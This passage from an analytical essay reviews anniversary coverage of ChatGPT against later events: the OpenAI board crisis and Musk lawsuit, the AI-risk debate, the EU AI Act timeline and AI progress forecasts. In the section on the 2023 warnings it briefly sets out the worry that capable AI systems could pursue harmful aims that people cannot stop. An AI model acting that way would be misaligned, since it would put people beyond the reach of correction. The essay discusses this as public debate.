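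Together, the later accounts present honesty as the main issue, as the board did in the statement that Thorbecke found vague. Safety still mattered, because some of the alleged falsehoods were about it. Bloomberg's "in part" therefore now looks more accurate than Allyn's simpler version, and Pierce was right that nobody outside the company yet knew enough to choose.

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, sued the company, accusing Altman and his deputy Greg Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. He asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company, and OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Ruwitch (2026), of NPR. Twelve former employees asked to be heard in the case and said that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots.

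On 18 May 2026, nine jurors found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted their advisory verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. They had deliberated for two hours. The verdict left OpenAI's structure intact. The jurors answered questions only about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), so they did not decide whether the company's leaders had betrayed its purpose. Musk announced an appeal, which may be difficult because the judge said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot", as Fortune (2026) reported.

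### Whether Big Tech was in charge

AFP drew the boldest conclusion from the crisis, writing that it had "erased any doubt that Big Tech is in charge". It quoted Margaret O'Mara, a historian of Silicon Valley at the University of Washington, who described a battle between idealists and capitalists in which "the capitalists won". AFP's claim about the whole industry needs more evidence than O'Mara's account of a fight inside one company.

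Investors and staff defeated OpenAI's board. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft helped to drive Altman's return by quickly hiring him and Brockman, while hundreds of employees threatened to resign. Of about 770 employees, 745 eventually signed the letter making that threat. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run an AI company without its researchers, and Microsoft had offered those researchers jobs. The staff also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a share sale OpenAI was arranging that would let them cash in some of their holdings. The sale valued the company at about $86 billion, the figure in Capital Brief's *From accident to US$86 billion startup*.

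The board was only partly defeated. Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had removed Altman, kept his seat. Altman and Brockman initially gave up theirs, and Altman agreed to an investigation. He rejoined the board when the investigation ended in March 2024.

O'Mara's division into idealists and capitalists also looks too simple given later evidence. A director could object to being lied to without objecting to profit, and D'Angelo was the chief executive of a technology company, Quora. Many employees presumably both believed in OpenAI's mission and wanted their shares to keep their value.

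OpenAI's later restructuring supports her verdict better than the crisis did. In May 2025 the company dropped a plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control, but in October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The change removed OpenAI's cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit received 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the directors, while Microsoft received 27%. The nonprofit therefore kept formal control, though the events of 2023 give reason to doubt how far it could use that control against the wishes of staff and investors.

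The restructuring does not support the idea that Microsoft controls OpenAI. AFP wrote that Microsoft "could soon land a seat" on the board, but it received only a non-voting observer position, which it gave up in July 2024. By 2026 its stake had fallen to 23.3%, slightly more than the nonprofit's 22.5%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. Microsoft also had little warning of Altman's dismissal, which would be surprising if it had controlled the company.

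AFP's argument about dependence was stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic needed more money and computing power than ordinary venture capitalists would supply, and they got much of both from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Such an important supplier can influence a company without owning it. But Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, because it had built its copilots on OpenAI's models and could not easily let the company collapse. This may be why Microsoft worked so hard to restore Altman.

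### Which rankings lasted

Google released Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, on 6 December 2023, less than a week after the anniversary. The release is consistent with Axios' claim that Google had been OpenAI's equal all along, but it doesn't confirm the claim, because Google could have caught up in the year after ChatGPT's launch.

Pierce's judgment about Anthropic has held up well. He described it as one of OpenAI's best and best-funded competitors when most coverage was about Microsoft and Google. Two years later, Struta named it alongside OpenAI as an example of the large model developers that investors were funding. Bloomberg's claim that Microsoft had vaulted ahead needs more qualification, because Microsoft's lead depended on models from OpenAI, in which it now holds less than a quarter of the shares.

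Apple's later conduct supports Axios' description of it as a laggard. It agreed to integrate a rival's chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, into the iPhone, its most important product. The deal led to an antitrust claim from SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reported that Apple had settled the claim while SpaceXAI continued its case against OpenAI. Apple still controlled the iPhone, however, and this was the kind of control Meta had feared.

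## The debate about AI risk and the response of governments

Many writers marking the anniversary said that ChatGPT had made people more anxious about AI and pushed governments to act, but they disagreed about which fears were reasonable. Their claims about governments are easier to check because the dates of the lawmaking are on record, and much of it began before ChatGPT.

### The warnings of spring 2023

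In March 2023 more than a thousand technologists, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their most advanced work for six months to allow time for regulation. In *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet*, a New Yorker essay from the week after the anniversary, Halpern (2023) quoted the letter's main questions, including some about propaganda and the automation of jobs, and one about whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

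A one-sentence statement in May 2023 called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman signed it, and so did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field.

The reasoning behind these warnings starts with how quickly AI is improving. If developers build systems that outperform people at most tasks before they know how to control them, those systems might pursue harmful aims even if nobody intended them to, and people might be unable to stop them.

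Halpern wrote that the letter's concerns "were not theoretical", but her examples were phishing emails and malware that researchers had produced with generative AI. These examples show that people can misuse existing systems, but they are weak evidence about whether people could lose control of future ones.

The pause the letter called for did not happen. AFP's report in The Star pointed out that Musk signed the letter and then started his own AI company within months. That is a reason to doubt his motives, but hardly those of Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

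### How the anniversary writers judged the danger

In The Conversation, Toby Walsh put AI safety first among five changes he attributed to ChatGPT. He wrote that it had forced governments to recognise "societal and existential challenges" as well as economic ones. Misinformation was among his biggest short-term worries, but he did not say how likely he thought extinction was.

Writing in The Conversation, Tim Gorichanaz called fears of extinction "far-fetched". He argued that ChatGPT was perhaps unique in being hyped both as the next big thing and as an existential risk, and he blamed a media environment that favours hype and investors who feed it. This helps to explain why dramatic claims spread, but such claims can still be true, and he gave no separate reason for thinking the extinction claim false. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford AI researcher, similarly told Bloomberg that "hype talk" creates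 anxiety. She wanted more education and context, but did not say whether the worst fears were mistaken.

On NPR, Kelly and Allyn discussed the idea that ChatGPT could be a step toward a machine that tries to overtake humanity. Allyn called it "a bit of an exaggeration, at least right now", and described the copyright lawsuits as "more attached to reality". With the qualification "at least right now", his view is compatible with the warnings, which were mainly about systems that did not yet exist.

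Before Allyn, Volpicelli (2023) had also mistakenly attributed the Bing chatbot's declaration of love to ChatGPT, in the March Politico article *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*. The error also shifts responsibility for releasing the Bing chatbot from Microsoft to OpenAI.

Much of the disagreement is about how well the faults of AI systems in 2023 predicted what later systems would be like. Jeff Clune told CNN's Thorbecke that many people look at what AI can do now and ignore its rate of improvement. He was talking mostly about work and wealth, but the point applies equally to the extinction debate. David Pierce, in an essay for The Verge that AIPressRoom copied, called the current products "still not very good". He compared AI with self-driving cars, which improved quickly at first but then needed much more work before they could be everywhere.

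AFP reported that industry observers wanted regulators to focus on people who make pornographic deepfakes of classmates, or on biased AI that screens out loan applicants. These harms have identifiable victims, which makes them easier to legislate against. Regulators can work on them and on extinction risk at the same time, although the two compete for attention. An Associated Press story that Newsday carried in December reported that some esteemed scientists feared for human existence, while others called this fear overblown or pointed to more immediate risks.

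### Vara's argument about blame

In her New York Times essay, Vauhini Vara was more concerned with who takes the blame for the mistakes AI already makes. She began with ChatGPT's false statements about her own life and argued that, over the year, people had learned to treat such faults as their own. Her main example was the lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They had to pay $5,000, and one of them told the judge it was embarrassing. She also mentioned the celebrity Chrissy Teigen, who mocked herself for not knowing whether a picture of the pope in a puffer coat was real.

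Vara then argued that blaming users excuses the companies and the people who run them, whose power the board crisis had just shown. She concluded that the public should ask whether companies ought to offer "lying chatbots and deepfake engines" at all.

She expected readers to object that people have always adapted to new technology and should learn to use it sensibly. She answered that this does not address whether the products should be released. She is right that people's ability to adapt to a product does not justify its release. But to show that the release was wrong, she would have to weigh the harm chatbots do against their benefits. The benefits she lists, such as finding breast cancers that doctors miss, come from other kinds of AI. She also does not consider options between unrestricted release and no release, such as making companies pay for the damage their products cause.

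The lawyers are a difficult case for her because lawyers must check what they file, whatever tool they use. But *Humiliated lawyers fined $5,000 for submitting ChatGPT hallucinations in court* (Shin, 2023) reported one of them explaining that he had "falsely assumed" ChatGPT was "like, a super search engine". That is an easy mistake to make with a program that writes fluent, detailed citations.

Courts have continued to hold users responsible. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over invented quotations and published its decision as a warning to others, according to 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that such penalties rose rapidly during 2025. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a worldwide tally, said he had recently seen ten cases from ten courts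 in one day. The rise may partly reflect wider use of AI, but fines have not stopped the errors, which strengthens Vara's case for looking at the products as well as their users.

### Whether the public became more worried

Bloomberg supported its claim that fear of AI was growing with an anecdote from Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. She said that people at conferences used to ask her what AI was and now worried that it would "take over the world".

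Surveys by the Pew Research Center show a similar change. In November 2021, 37% of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 52% in August 2023.

The timing suggests that ChatGPT contributed a good deal to the increase, but the surveys cannot separate its effect from that of the public warnings and news coverage that followed. The question also covers every kind of worry, including privacy and jobs, so it does not show how many people feared extinction. Concern has stayed near its new level and was 50% in Pew's 2025 survey.

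### What ChatGPT changed in Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. The proposal regulated AI systems according to the risk of their intended purpose. That approach is hard to apply to general-purpose systems such as chatbots, which people can use for almost anything. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023) notes that the proposal did not address such systems.

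National governments were already debating how EU law should treat general-purpose AI when ChatGPT launched. They agree their position on EU laws in the Council of the EU, whose press release of 6 December 2022, *Council of EU* (2022), announced new provisions on general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had been out for six days by then, but the European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* dates the Council's text to 25 November, five days before the launch. The Council wanted the Commission to decide later how some of the requirements for high-risk systems should apply to general-purpose ones.

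ChatGPT had more influence on the European Parliament. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading its work on the bill, said ChatGPT "kind of boom, exploded" and quickly removed any remaining doubt about the need for rules, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe's first AI rules*, an Associated Press story from May 2023. By March, negotiators were discussing duties for every provider of a general-purpose system, such as assessing the risk of misuse. A later draft would have made developers disclose the copyrighted material they used for training. The Parliament adopted its amendments in June.

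Others were wary of reacting to one product. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, said in March 2023 that "we're not going to regulate this", because another application would soon come along. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned against adapting laws to "the latest fad".

Walsh wrote on the anniversary that the EU seemed to be sacrificing its early lead. He was probably referring to a late dispute in which France, Germany and Italy argued for regulating uses of AI rather than the underlying models. GZERO Media reported that their plan would require developers to publish information about safety tests but would not penalize them for withholding it. One member of the European Parliament called the plan "a declaration of war".

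Nine days after the anniversary, the European Parliament and the Council announced a provisional agreement on the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*. The agreement included obligations for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, according to SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act*. ChatGPT probably helped get direct duties on the developers of such models into the Act, though it did not cause the Act itself.

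The EU published the final law in July 2024 and amended it in May 2026. The table gives the main dates from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on prohibited uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement begins |
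| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the 2026 amendment |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complained that the EU had only given itself more time. Frederico Oliveira Da Silva, of the European consumer group BEUC, had the opposite worry in May 2023. He expected companies to ask for more time and wondered what would happen to people before the law took full effect, which will be more than five years after he spoke.

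The observers AFP cited have now got part of what they wanted. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the new bans cover AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, and credit-scoring AI is classed as high-risk. That ban took effect this month, and the credit-scoring rules will apply from December 2027.

### Bletchley, Washington and other governments

Some governments acted in response to ChatGPT in 2023. Italy briefly banned the chatbot over a privacy breach, and China drafted rules requiring security assessments for products that use generative AI.

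The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park offers the best support for Walsh's claim about existential challenges. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration there recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. But the declaration was not binding, and at a later summit in Paris, in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

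The anniversary writers disagreed more sharply about President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Walsh thought it had "catapulted the US to the forefront" of AI regulation, while Pierce called it "fairly generic" and Halpern thought it read "more like a wish list than an order". Much of the order directed federal agencies to write standards and reports, which fits the sceptics' description. But "generic" is a poor description of its requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The White House had already published non-binding principles on AI, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

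The main weakness of Biden's order was that the next president could cancel it. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* reports. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which framed AI policy around American leadership and removing barriers to innovation. He also told his advisers to identify actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy.

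The Associated Press judged in December 2023 that Congress was a long way from making lasting rules. Three years later, Congress has not passed a general law on the most capable AI models, though its members have proposed several bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

### How the forecasts turned out

Gorichanaz thought 2024 might bring a slowdown, as developers ran into technical limits and shortages of chips and servers. Pierce's prediction that the industry would move even faster than in ChatGPT's first year was closer to what happened. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a faster trend in AI capabilities since 2024. Gorichanaz was right that regulation was on the way, at least in Europe.

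Todd, who writes about the future of AI, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. Todd had guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important ones by October 2026.

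Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated progress on a test of computer use, where they expected 60% and AI scored 72.6%, and on a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 percentage points too low.

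Pierce saw "absolutely no reason" to expect AGI "anytime soon". He gave no date, so events cannot strictly prove him wrong, but the claim was too strong even in 2023, because the rate of improvement Clune described was a reason to take the possibility seriously. Progress since then has strengthened that reason.

Axios expected AI systems to begin to "take action on their own", although it noted that OpenAI and others had been slow to allow this. AI agents now do so routinely. Todd cites estimates by the evaluation group METR of the longest tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a person. Most forecasters expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

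The election forecasts were only partly right. Walsh noted that more than four billion people would be asked to vote in 2024 and wondered whether AI would unleash "a wave of misinformation". Gorichanaz thought it "virtually certain" that people would use generative AI to spread political falsehoods, and they did. In January 2024, for example, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

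There is much less evidence of a wave of AI-made election disinformation. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), a report by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the American election result. It cautioned that there was too little data on how such material affects voters to rule out an effect.
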